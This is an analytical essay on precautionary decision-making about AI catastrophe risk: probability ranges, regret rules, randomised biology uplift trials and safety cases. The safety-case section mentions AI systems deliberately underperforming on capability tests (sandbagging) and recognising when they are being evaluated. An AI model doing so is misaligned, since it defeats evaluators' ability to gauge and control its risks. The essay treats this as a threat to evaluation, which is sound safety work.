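More evidence may not narrow such a range. Two theories of how AI could cause a catastrophe may fit everything that has happened so far equally well and differ only in what they predict next. Bayes' rule then leaves their relative plausibility unchanged. Suppose that under one theory, novices fail at laboratory work because they lack instructions, and the probability that the biology model helps them is 40%. Under the other, they fail because they lack manual skill, and the probability is 1%. Someone who is 80% confident in the instructions theory would estimate the probability at 32%, while someone who is 10% confident in it would estimate 4.9%, just below the threshold. If the next model scores higher on a written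 biology exam, neither has a reason to change their estimate, because both theories predicted that result.

This is a good argument against relying on evidence that both theories predict, but other evidence can distinguish between them. The two people could agree in advance on a test in which novices use the model for a difficult laboratory task. Suppose the chance of success is 50% if the instructions theory is true and 10% if the manual-skill theory is true. One success would raise the lower estimate from 4.9% to 15%, and seven independent failures would reduce the higher one from 32% to about 3%. Tests like this are hard to find for catastrophes that involve whole societies, where the two sides may disagree even about what an observation means. For example, if a new model finds thousands of software flaws, some people will see it as a weapon and others as a way to repair the software.

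### Choosing with a range of probabilities

Until someone runs such tests, the developer may have only an imprecise probability. When a technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, Tokson recommends a maximin strategy, which means choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. Taken literally, this strategy has the strange result that the developer of the biology model should leave out the safeguards. Safeguards make a catastrophe less likely but do not rule it out, so the worst outcome with them is a catastrophe plus their cost, a loss of 1,002, compared with 1,000 without them.

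The usual remedy is to compare expected losses across the range of probabilities. With the earlier figures, the expected loss is 2 + 10q with safeguards and 50q without them, where q is again the probability of the link. There are at least three ways to choose when q is a range:

- **Worst-case rule:** find the highest expected loss of each option anywhere in the range, and choose the option for which it is lowest. Decision theorists call this Γ-maximin.
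- **Regret rule:** do the same with regret, the extra loss from not choosing the best option for the true q.
- **Confidence approach:** use a wider range, held with more confidence, when more is at stake, and then choose using that range.

The worst-case and regret rules agree when the experts' estimates run from 1% to 40%, but not when they run from 1% to 6%.

| Range of q | What the rule compares | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Choice |
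|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 40% | Highest expected loss | 20 | 6 | Safeguards |
| 1% to 40% | Highest regret | 14 | 1.6 | Safeguards |
| 1% to 6% | Highest expected loss | 3 | 2.6 | Safeguards |
| 1% to 6% | Highest regret | 0.4 | 1.6 | No safeguards |

Both expected losses rise with q, so the worst case is always at the top of the range. The worst-case rule therefore gives the same result for a range of 1% to 6% as for 6% alone, which is above the 5% threshold. The regret rule depends on both ends of the range. Each percentage point between the true q and the threshold adds 0.4 to the regret from the wrong choice. The bottom of the range is four points below the threshold and the top is only one point above it, so needless safeguards could cause more regret than missing ones.

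Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, apply the regret rule to the earlier choice between watching and treating a patient. Under this rule, the doctor should treat if the midpoint of the range is above the threshold. The midpoints here are 20.5% and 3.5%. The worst-case and regret rules disagree only when the threshold lies between the midpoint and the top of the range, and a regulator can check this before debating which rule is better.

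The worst-case rule can be very wasteful. Suppose the range for q is 1% to 90% and the developer can again keep the model in-house, at a loss of 10. The worst-case loss is 11 with safeguards, so the developer keeps the model in-house. If q is 1%, it loses 10 instead of the 2.1 it would have lost with safeguards, in order to avoid an extra loss of 1 if q were 90%. Under the regret rule it would add safeguards. But the regret rule also depends entirely on the two ends of the range, and one eccentric expert can move either of them.

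Decision theorist Brian Hill's confidence approach deals with this by taking into account how confident people are in each range. An assessor might have moderate confidence that q is between 2% and 4%, but high confidence only that it is between 1% and 40%. The developer should release without safeguards if it uses the narrower range, and add them if it uses the wider one. A second model might help with petty fraud, with every cost and loss a thousandth as large. The threshold is still 5%, so the worst-case and regret rules give the same answer for both models when the range is the same. Under the confidence approach, moderate confidence may be enough for the fraud model, while the higher stakes of the biology model require the wider range.

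*Climate change assessments* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2017) examines how the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, could inform formal decision-making. The IPCC uses one scale for the likelihood of an outcome and another for its confidence in a finding, and it is not obvious how to combine them. In 2018, the same researchers proposed a model of the two scales, intended to make the findings more consistent and more useful for decisions. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the IPCC could not implement this model coherently and that the model might mislead readers. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill reply to criticism of their proposal in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (2025).

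AI evaluators who adopted the approach would face a similar problem. Someone has to make a value judgement about how much confidence a given level of harm requires. If a regulator demands near certainty, the only probability range that qualifies may be 0% to 100%, and then the evidence makes no difference.

### Peterson's results and the defence of precaution

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that the precautionary principle is incoherent, because precise versions of it conflict with other plausible conditions on rational choice. One version rules out whichever option is more likely to lead to a catastrophe, and treats two options as equally good if a catastrophe is equally likely under both. Suppose two policies each carry a 10% chance of catastrophe and differ only in the likely death toll. Policy A has an 8% chance of killing a million people and a 2% chance of killing a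 billion, while policy B has a 2% chance of killing a million and an 8% chance of killing a billion. Policy A is clearly better, but this version of the principle treats the two as equally good. A defender can easily avoid this problem by dropping the claim that equally likely catastrophes make two options equally good.

Peterson's other result is harder to avoid and concerns a weaker rule. This rule rejects one option in favor of another only if the first makes a catastrophe sufficiently more likely, the catastrophes are equally bad under both options, and neither is negligibly unlikely. The rule conflicts with the idea that benefits can sometimes compensate for risk. If an AI system would prevent millions of deaths from disease every year, some people would accept a noticeably higher chance of catastrophe in exchange. Anyone who would accept one such trade has to give up the rule.

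Another philosopher, Thomas Boyer-Kassem, objected that Peterson had assumed too much, because people usually appeal to precaution when they cannot compare all the probabilities or weigh a catastrophe against ordinary benefits on a single scale. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that the conflict remains in these cases. His proofs require only that the decision-maker finds at least one option acceptable in every choice, not a complete ranking of options or probabilities. For the result about trade-offs, it is enough that the riskier option is acceptable in a single pair of options. Steel doubted that anyone could say, without being arbitrary, which increase in the risk of catastrophe would exactly offset a given benefit, but Stewart points out that his proof does not need an exact offset.

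These results are a serious problem for any rule that gives avoiding catastrophe absolute priority, but not for the worst-case rule as applied to the biology model. A developer following the worst-case rule still weighs costs against risks, but uses a pessimistic probability. With a range of 1% to 40%, the developer would pay at most 16 for safeguards, even though a catastrophe is five times as likely without them.

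Other defenders limit when the principle applies. In 2006 Stephen Gardiner argued for a version built on maximin, using conditions adapted from the philosopher John Rawls. The decision-maker must have little reliable information about probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic. These conditions exclude the wasteful choice described above, where the developer kept the model in-house to reduce its worst expected loss from 11 to 10, because the developer cannot regard the model's usefulness to vaccine researchers as unimportant. Gardiner's principle is more plausible for a system that might escape human control, provided that people could live well enough without it.

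Steel defends a broader principle that requires precautions to be proportionate. A version of the principle must not forbid the measure it recommends, and among the measures that would work, the decision-maker should prefer those with fewer harmful side effects. Suppose a regulator bans a model because it might contribute to a pandemic. The ban might also contribute to one by delaying a vaccine. If a mere possibility of harm is enough to rule something out, both the model and the ban are ruled out, so the regulator needs a stricter standard of evidence. This is a sensible test of a proposed rule, but it does not tell the regulator how strict the standard should be.

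### Which possibilities are too remote to count?

Under the worst-case rule, whoever sets the upper end of the probability range largely makes the decision. Raising it from 4.9% to 5.1% is enough to require safeguards. Most defenders of precaution therefore add a de minimis condition, which excludes possibilities below a minimum level of plausibility. Without this condition, the fear that 5G mobile networks will ruin the health of whole populations would justify shutting them down, because the imagined harm is so large.

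Requiring a possibility to meet a minimum probability seems to conflict with the claim that precaution is for cases without probabilities. The two are compatible if the probabilities are vague instead of absent. A known mechanism, independent lines of evidence and similar past events can show that a possibility is realistic without giving it an exact probability.

What to do is less clear when the estimate itself is unreliable, a problem Carter and Peterson raised in 2015. If an assessor multiplies the estimated probability of a catastrophe by the probability that the estimate is sound, greater doubt makes the catastrophe look less likely, even though doubt seems to call for more caution. Suppose a risk model gives a probability of 0.1%, and the assessor is 90% confident in the model. Multiplying gives 0.09%. But if the true probability is 5% whenever the model is wrong, the overall probability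 is 0.59%. Multiplying alone is correct only if there is no risk when the model is wrong. With a cutoff of 0.5%, an assessor who only multiplied would disregard a catastrophe that the full calculation places above the cutoff.

To avoid a sharp cutoff, Dominitz and Manski propose giving each state of the world a "degree of membership" between 0 and 1, which measures how far the decision-maker counts that state as possible. Standard decision theory treats each state as either possible or impossible. Unlike probabilities, degrees of membership need not add up to 1. The decision-maker multiplies the regret in each state by its degree of membership and then applies the regret rule.

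In the biology example, suppose two research groups estimate q at 1% and 6%. If both estimates have full membership, the highest regret is 1.6 with safeguards and 0.4 without, so the developer releases without them. The developer could instead discount the 1% estimate without ruling it out, perhaps because it comes from a badly designed study. Lowering its membership to 0.2 reduces the regret from needless safeguards to 0.32, which makes safeguards the better choice.

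Dominitz and Manski also include a residual state, "none of the above", for possibilities that nobody has listed. Its consequences are unknown, but the developer may be able to bound them. Suppose again that both estimates have full membership, and that in the residual state releasing without safeguards is never better than using them and could be worse by up to 30. Safeguards are then the right choice if the residual state's membership is above about 0.05, because 0.05 × 30 is about equal to the 1.6 at stake on the other side. This lets people debate a specific number instead of a vague worry about unknown dangers. But nobody has a good method for choosing the membership of a state they cannot describe, and Dominitz and Manski admit that this may be difficult. They plan empirical research on whether decision-makers find the idea useful.

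### When the precaution is dangerous too

The residual state favoured safeguards only because every unforeseen harm it included came from releasing the model without them. If safeguards could also turn out worse by up to 30 for unforeseen reasons, the highest regret from such surprises is the same for both options, so unknown dangers no longer favour either.

A regulator who considers the worst case for releasing a model also has to consider the worst case for restricting it. Known dangers of a precaution can enter the calculation directly. Suppose there is a probability r that the safeguards block researchers during a natural outbreak, causing a loss of 40. The expected loss with safeguards is then 2 + 10q + 40r, and the threshold for action rises from 5% to 5% plus r. If r could be as high as 20% and q as high as 40%, the worst-case expected loss is 14 with safeguards and 20 without, so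 the safeguards are still better. But if q could only be as high as 20%, the worst-case expected loss is 12 with safeguards and 10 without, so even a developer following the worst-case rule should leave them out.

Some decisions about AI have large dangers on both sides. A government might fear that continuing development will lead to a catastrophe, but also that a pause will let a less careful country take the lead. Suppose the wrong choice between these two policies leads to a loss of 50, the right one leads to no loss, and a compromise, such as slower development under close supervision, leads to a loss of 30 in either case. If the government has no idea which danger is real, it should compromise under both the worst-case rule and the regret rule, because a certain loss of 30 is better than a possible loss of 50.

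Stewart suggests a different procedure as one way to combine trade-offs with precaution. It keeps only the options that have the lowest expected loss for at least one probability in the range, then applies the worst-case rule to them. The first step does not change the result for the biology model, because every option has its highest expected loss at the top of the range, and the option that does best there survives. In the government's decision, the first step eliminates the compromise. Either continuing or pausing has an expected loss of 25 or less at every probability, so the compromise, with a loss of 30, is never the best option. A cautious government would have good reason to object, since the compromise is the only policy that protects it against both dangers.

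### One release or a hundred

A precautionary rule also has to specify how many decisions it covers at once. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, argues that this choice can determine whether precaution applies to AI. Each new system may bring real benefits and add so little to the probability of extinction that a regulator who assesses one system at a time never reaches the threshold for precaution, even though the combined risk may be far above it. She draws on Johanna Thoma's work on cumulative risk, and adds that the principle itself gives no reason to prefer either scope. Given how governments have handled climate change, she doubts that politicians will choose to assess the systems together.

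Suppose a regulator ignores any risk below 1%, and each release independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Every release passes, but the chance that at least one of a hundred releases causes a catastrophe is about 9.5%. Companies could also split one large upgrade into several small ones to stay below the limit.

Much of this problem comes from the cutoff. If a catastrophe costs 1,000, each release adds an expected loss of about 1. A safeguard that costs 0.5 per release and removes 80% of the risk reduces that loss by about 0.8, so it is worth having whether the regulator considers one release or a hundred. When harms depend on one another, as in the earlier payment-system example, comparing expected losses one release at a time does not help in the same way, and the regulator has to evaluate restrictions on several systems together. A regulator that uses a cutoff should apply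 it to the total risk from all releases over a stated period and divide the permitted risk among them.

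## Controlled trials of AI help with dangerous tasks

A regulator can divide a total allowed risk among several releases only if it knows roughly how much risk each model adds. Nobody can measure this for most steps between a model and a catastrophe. The exception is uplift, the capability a model adds, which researchers can measure by giving the model to some people, withholding it from others and counting how many in each group succeed at the task.

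### How a randomised trial isolates one link

A randomised trial assigns people by chance to work with or without the AI model. The two groups are then alike on average in determination, education and every other trait, so a difference in their success rates comes from either the model or luck, and statistics can show how large a difference luck is likely to produce. Comparing people who happen to use AI with people who don't would be misleading, because the users may be more determined or better educated, which would make them succeed more often even without AI.

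The organisers also hold the rest of the causal chain fixed. They give everyone in one group access to the model, sometimes with its safeguards switched off so that the result does not depend on how hard they are to bypass. Every participant attempts the task, so the trial does not measure how many people would attempt an attack. The task is a harmless substitute for part of an attack, and the trial ends before any step that would hurt someone.

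These trials compare the model with whatever the control group may use, usually the ordinary internet, so the measured uplift depends on that baseline. A trial that compares people using several companies' models with people using no AI cannot show what one more model would add to those already on the market.

### Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked without guidance on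 five tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous questions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome, which the researchers registered before the trial, was success at all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group and five in the control group achieved it.

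| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Core task: cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Core task A | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Core task B | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| Warm-up task | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
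| Follow-up task | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

The P value of 0.759 means that if AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well about 76% of the time. None of the other results reaches the 5% level either, so the official finding is no significant difference.

### How large an effect could the trial have found?

Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Subject-matter experts and experienced forecasters predicted lower rates of 12% and 27%. The tasks were much harder than anyone had expected, and so few people finished that the trial lost most of its statistical power.

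Hong and colleagues calculate that, given the control group's 6.6% completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would mean a completion rate of about 12% with AI. For an 80% chance of a significant result with the test they used, the true rate with AI would have had to be roughly 22%, more than three times the control rate. The trial would therefore probably have found no significant effect even if the model had doubled the number of novices able to do this work.

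The control group had five successes, so the AI group would have needed 13 to reach statistical significance. It had four, but two more would have put it ahead. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, warns in its public summary that one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

The three core tasks also provide an example of correlated links. If success at each task had been independent of success at the others, about 2% of the AI group and 1% of the control group would have completed all three. The actual rates were 5.2% and 6.6%, so the same people tended to succeed repeatedly, partly because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt one of the other core tasks. Multiplying the separate success rates would have underestimated the combined rate by a factor of between two and six.

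### What "no significant difference" leaves out

The confidence interval on the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters and with AI more than doubling it. A reader who sees only the verdict may miss this and conclude that AI does not help. Under a rule-out standard that required the developer to exclude a doubling, the same trial would lead to safeguards.

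The verdict also leaves out how quickly people worked and how far they got. People with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed the step in 21 cases. They estimate an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI made people more likely to reach a later step. Partial progress matters for safety because an attacker who gets further in eight weeks may finish in sixteen.

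The main outcome is some evidence against a large effect. Four successes against five are about four times as probable if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the completion rate, assuming that every possible control rate was equally plausible before the trial. A developer who had been 30% sure of a doubling should therefore have dropped to about 10%, which is still twice the 5% threshold for action in the earlier example with cheap safeguards.

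### The reanalysis and its limits

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model. It allows for differences in skill between participants, and it assumes that the effects of AI on the various tasks resemble one another to some degree, so that the results of one task inform the estimates for the rest. For a "typical" task of this kind, the model puts the success rate with AI at 1.42 times the rate without it, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (It is a coincidence that both intervals end at 2.62.)

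A reader can recover most of the underlying distribution from these three numbers. The logarithm of a ratio usually follows a roughly normal distribution. The logarithms of 0.74 and 2.62 are −0.30 and 0.96, and a 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 0.32. The centre is the logarithm of 1.42, which is 0.35. A ratio of 1 has a logarithm of 0, which is 1.09 standard deviations below the centre, so the probability that the ratio exceeds 1 is 86%. The same steps give the probability of exceeding any other ratio.

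| Smallest ratio that counts as uplift | Probability that the true ratio is higher |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86% |
| 1.5 | 43% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 1% |

The approximation is close, since Hong and colleagues' own figure for a ratio above 1 is 85.5%. A developer can use this table to compare its threshold with 14% if it considers only a doubling dangerous, or with 1% if it worries only about a tripling.

These probabilities are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers chose this analysis after their planned one did not give a precise answer. They fitted four models and selected the one that best predicted results left out of the fitting, but it did only slightly better than a version that treated the tasks as unrelated. All four gave similar pooled estimates, which is reassuring, but they differed on individual tasks.

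The model's estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that the tasks resemble one another. On the main outcome, the observed ratio was 0.79, but the model's estimate is 1.32, with a 78% probability that AI helps. The direction changed because the model includes data from people who succeeded at some tasks and not at others. That is reasonable if AI helps with the hardest combinations of tasks about as much as with easier ones, but the trial has too few completions to check this. The five tasks are also not a random sample from a larger population, so nobody can say exactly what a "typical" task is. Participants chose which of the available tasks to work on, which makes the effect on any single task harder to interpret.

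A developer can therefore base its beliefs on a post-hoc model for now, but to confirm an effect, someone would have to register the same model in advance and apply it to a new trial.

### Amazon's fixed criteria

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, take the opposite approach and set a demanding standard for their verdict in advance. Their study for Amazon covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The 527 participants, who had limited training in the relevant science, wrote plans for fictional attacks but did not carry out any part of them. Experts who did not know whether the writer had used AI then rated each plan on accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success.

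One group wrote plans with the help of an unreleased model, and another wrote them with a search engine alone. A third group started with the search engine and revised the same plans on a second day with the model. This allowed two comparisons, one for writing a plan from scratch and one for improving an existing plan. For the study to find "material uplift" in a domain, at least one rating had to meet all of these conditions:

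- The improvement is significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter as the number of tests grows.
- The improvement is at least 10% of the rating scale.
- Both of these hold for writing from scratch and also for revising.

Only the radiological domain passed. In the chemical domain, plans improved practically but not technically when people revised them with AI. The biological and nuclear domains showed no material uplift. Experts still judged some of the model's instruction to be expert-level in all four domains, from 19% of cases in biology to 69% in chemistry.

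The correction is needed because a study with many ratings is likely to produce some impressive differences by chance. If a model has no effect and researchers run 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The 10% improvement requirement is needed because a large enough study can make a trivial difference statistically significant. A company that evaluates its own product also has a motive to decide afterwards that a worrying result was not the one that mattered, so Gupta and colleagues recommend setting measurable criteria before collecting data.

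But the conditions also make it likely that a real improvement will be missed. Suppose the model improves a rating by exactly 10% of the scale. Because of random error, the measured improvement will reach 10% only about half the time in each comparison. It will reach 10% in both comparisons between a quarter and half of the time, and some of those results may then fail the significance test. Having several ratings gives more chances to pass, but the rule is still biased towards finding no material uplift.

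Requiring uplift in both comparisons is hard to justify on safety grounds. An attacker who gets a great deal of help with revising a plan is dangerous even if the model is useless for starting one. In at least one domain, Gupta and colleagues found that people did significantly better in one comparison and significantly worse in the other. Such a domain cannot meet their requirement on that rating, however large the improvement. A rule designed to avoid missing uplift would treat uplift in either comparison as sufficient.

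Another problem with the second comparison is that no group revised its plans without AI, so some of the improvement on the second day could come from having another day to think. Requiring uplift in both comparisons makes a false alarm from the extra time alone less likely, but a control group for the second day would solve the problem without increasing the number of misses.

In practice, Amazon added safeguards both where the results met the criteria and where they only came close. When it tested the model again, the results no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because a model can fall short of such strict criteria and still give substantial help. To show that the safeguards worked, a study would have to show that the remaining uplift is probably below 10% of the scale.

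### The Los Alamos case against testing

At the other extreme, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a three-day procedure common in biological research. Five had only the internet, and five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, one person in the internet group and three in the AI group completed all three days. After a second attempt, the totals were three in the internet group and four in the AI group. A final chemical test confirmed the product for two of those three and three of those four.

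With five people in each group, a one-sided test reaches significance at the 5% level only if the groups differ by at least four successes, such as five against one. Three successes against one gives a P value of 0.26. Staff also helped people who were stuck, which makes both groups' success rates hard to interpret. The researchers claim only that the results are consistent with uplift.

They also argue that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies in general, because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, the outcome is too hard to measure, and regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. They say researchers should instead watch participants closely and record where they go wrong, to learn how AI helps or hinders them. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model repeatedly told volunteers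 to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. Unlike a success rate, an observation like this can suggest a safeguard, such as having a model refuse to give instructions for operating specific laboratory equipment.

This is a strong argument for close observation, but not for giving up formal inference. Random assignment is designed to deal with differences between people, and larger samples reduce the noise those differences cause. The claim that regulators do not need a yes or no is also doubtful, because a developer eventually has to release the model or hold it back. If the study has no rule for moving from observations to a decision, the developer will make one up after seeing the observations.

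Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest basing the sample size on how likely an attacker is to give up. For a dedicated attacker with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, they recommend at least 100 people in the AI group, to detect successes that occur about 1% of the time. But with 100 people, the chance of seeing even one such success is only 63%. Raising it to 95% would take about 300 people.

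### Fixing the rule without reducing the result to a verdict

A binding rule combined with a published probability addresses both Amazon's concern about shifting criteria and the Los Alamos objection to bare verdicts. For example, a developer could register that it will add safeguards if the probability that AI at least doubles success on a typical task is above 5%. Given Hong and colleagues' estimate of about 14%, the developer would have to add safeguards and could not avoid doing so by changing the criterion.

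Researchers can sometimes change a trial's analysis plan without undermining it. Hong and colleagues changed their statistical test when completions turned out to be rare, and they relaxed the success criterion for one task after the trial had ended. Such changes would normally be suspicious, but they made them before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI, so they could not have chosen them to favour one group. The cell culture results show why trials need this safeguard. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, AI users did significantly better at this task (80% against 63%, P = 0.025). But with five tasks and no correction for multiple comparisons, there is a chance of up to about 23% that at least one comparison looks significant even if AI has no effect.

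*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 recommendations for such trials, including registering plans, keeping the model version fixed, and checking whether the control group secretly uses AI. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted to occasional use, and leaving them out did not change any conclusion. The AI group also received two newer models partway through, so the result reflects a mixture of models. The guidelines advise researchers to state which population, task and model a finding applies to, and to treat the finding as evidence about that combination only.

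The guidelines recommend that researchers stop dividing results into significant and non-significant ones, report effect sizes with confidence intervals, and describe the evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong". This preserves the information that decision-makers need. But the guidelines also set a stricter limit of P < 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, because false findings in a young field set bad precedents. Hong and colleagues' AI group would have needed 18 successes instead of 13 to meet this limit, given five successes in the control group. The stricter limit makes sense for a claim that other researchers will build on, but not as a condition for adding cheap safeguards.

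### Larger gains on computer-based tasks

AI appears to help much more when the task does not involve a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with access to language models to novices with only the internet. The participants worked on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Results from experts using the internet were available for four of the sets, and the novices with AI did better on three of them.

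This interval starts just above the top of Hong and colleagues' interval for a typical laboratory task, so the two do not overlap. Part of the difference comes from the use of ratios. In cell culture, 55% of the control group succeeded, so even a perfect assistant could have raised the success rate by a factor of at most 1.8. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, puts the accuracies behind the 4.16 at about 5% without AI and 17% with it. If that is right, the gain was about 12 percentage points. The gain in cell culture was about 14 points, but the ratio was only 1.25. A threshold based only on "fourfold uplift" would therefore treat two gains of similar size very differently, so studies should report both success rates along with the ratio.

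The rest of the gap probably reflects a real difference between answering questions and doing laboratory work. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because video can show hand movements that text can only describe. For one core task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and novices often could not spot these errors, though an expert might have. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no quicker to request the right ones.

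Novices may also get less help from the models than they could. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices who were using them. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. But Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, did better at cell culture, so it is uncertain how much novices would benefit from learning to use AI well.

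The two studies test different links in the causal chain. The computer-based result is good evidence that AI helps novices understand and plan. The laboratory result suggests that much of this help does not lead to practical success, at least with the models of mid-2025. A developer would therefore overestimate the danger if it applied the fourfold figure to the whole chain. If it relied only on the laboratory result, it might miss a growing ability that could matter as soon as someone overcomes the practical obstacles.

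### Experts, newer models and determined attackers

All the participants in these trials were novices. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay on an online forum, argues that this is probably the wrong group to study, because AI will help experts reach dangerous capabilities first. A trained biologist can recognise a wrong answer and may need help with only one obstacle. But there are far more novices than experts, so a small gain for each novice could still add many capable people. Trials with experts would also be harder to run. A researcher who worked on the laboratory trial writes in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that experts are harder to recruit and that success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

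Trial results also go out of date quickly. Four new leading models came out during the laboratory trial, and by October 2026 all the models in it were more than a year old. According to the METR post, the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, while companies typically have only days or weeks between finishing a model and deciding whether to release it. The author proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check cheaper tests, which companies can apply to each new model. The trials would show how much practical success to expect from a given score on those tests, although the relationship might change as models improve.

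Volunteers differ from attackers in their circumstances as well as their intentions. Hong and colleagues paid their participants and gave them a fully equipped laboratory, but barred them from studying the tasks outside the sessions and from asking other people for help. A determined attacker could spend years on the work, recruit others and use software built around the model, but might also lack equipment and have to work in secret. Because these differences have opposing effects, it is unclear whether trials underestimate or overestimate the help an attacker would get.

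An average can also hide a few people whom AI helps enormously. Suppose the model raises the chance of success from 6.6% to 100% for one novice in 50 and does nothing for anyone else. The average success rate would rise only to about 8.5%, and a trial of 153 people could hardly distinguish that increase from luck. But if a thousand people tried, about 19 more would succeed. For catastrophic risks, the developer needs to know about the most successful users, and trials of this size are poor at finding them.

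The laboratory trial also did not require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, combine the separate tasks into one project or turn a product into a weapon. Even a large uplift in skill might therefore produce a much smaller increase in the risk of an attack. The forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

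## Safety cases and how sure they can be

A trial tests one link in the causal chain from a model to a catastrophe, but the developer has to decide about the whole system. A safety case sets out how the developer combines the trial's results with test scores, expert judgement and assumptions about attackers to make that decision. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other industries, including aviation and the railways, adopted it later.

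*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The owner may feel safe because the robber is an infant (inability), because he is in jail (control), because he does not steal (trustworthiness), or because a reliable security company vouches that the diamond is secure (deference). Developers can argue that an AI system is safe in the same four ways. Inability is the simplest argument, but it stops working once a system is capable of serious harm.

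### An argument that a model is too weak for cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents an inability argument for cyber misuse. The argument's main claim is that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test that directly, so the template breaks it into narrower claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support.

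For known kinds of attack, the developer describes risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a person without technical expertise looks for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer must show that the system cannot raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. It gives the system hacking exercises, in which the solver has to find a hidden string of characters, and checks that the score stays below an apprentice's. (A trial with human participants could supply this evidence too.)

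| Claim | Support | Possible defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| The system does not help attackers with known kinds of attack | It fails under the easiest risk models | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| The system poses no risk of new kinds of attack | Monitoring, a procedure for revising the case, an emergency shutdown plan | Harm spreads faster than monitoring detects it; commercial pressure prevents a shutdown |
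| The system cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level | Low scores on the hacking exercises | Evaluators choose tasks the system does badly; combined scores miss real abilities |
| The low scores reflect real inability | Thorough prompting, added tools, extra training on the task | Attackers have better training data; the system underperforms on purpose |

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines this template and describes how a defeater can challenge a claim, the evidence for it, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. For example, if the system scores below the apprentice level, a reviewer could point to a non-expert who succeeded with its help, find an error in the scoring, or argue that the exercises are too unlike real attacks.

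Goemans and colleagues focus on the easiest risk models, reasoning that a system that cannot help with basic attacks is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This reasoning can be challenged because, as in biology, a model that is useless to novices may still help experts. A developer should therefore test the model's usefulness to each group separately.

Low scores can also mislead, because a system may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. By September 2026, OpenAI was advising developers to track whether their models recognise that they are being tested, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express.

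### How the doubt drops out

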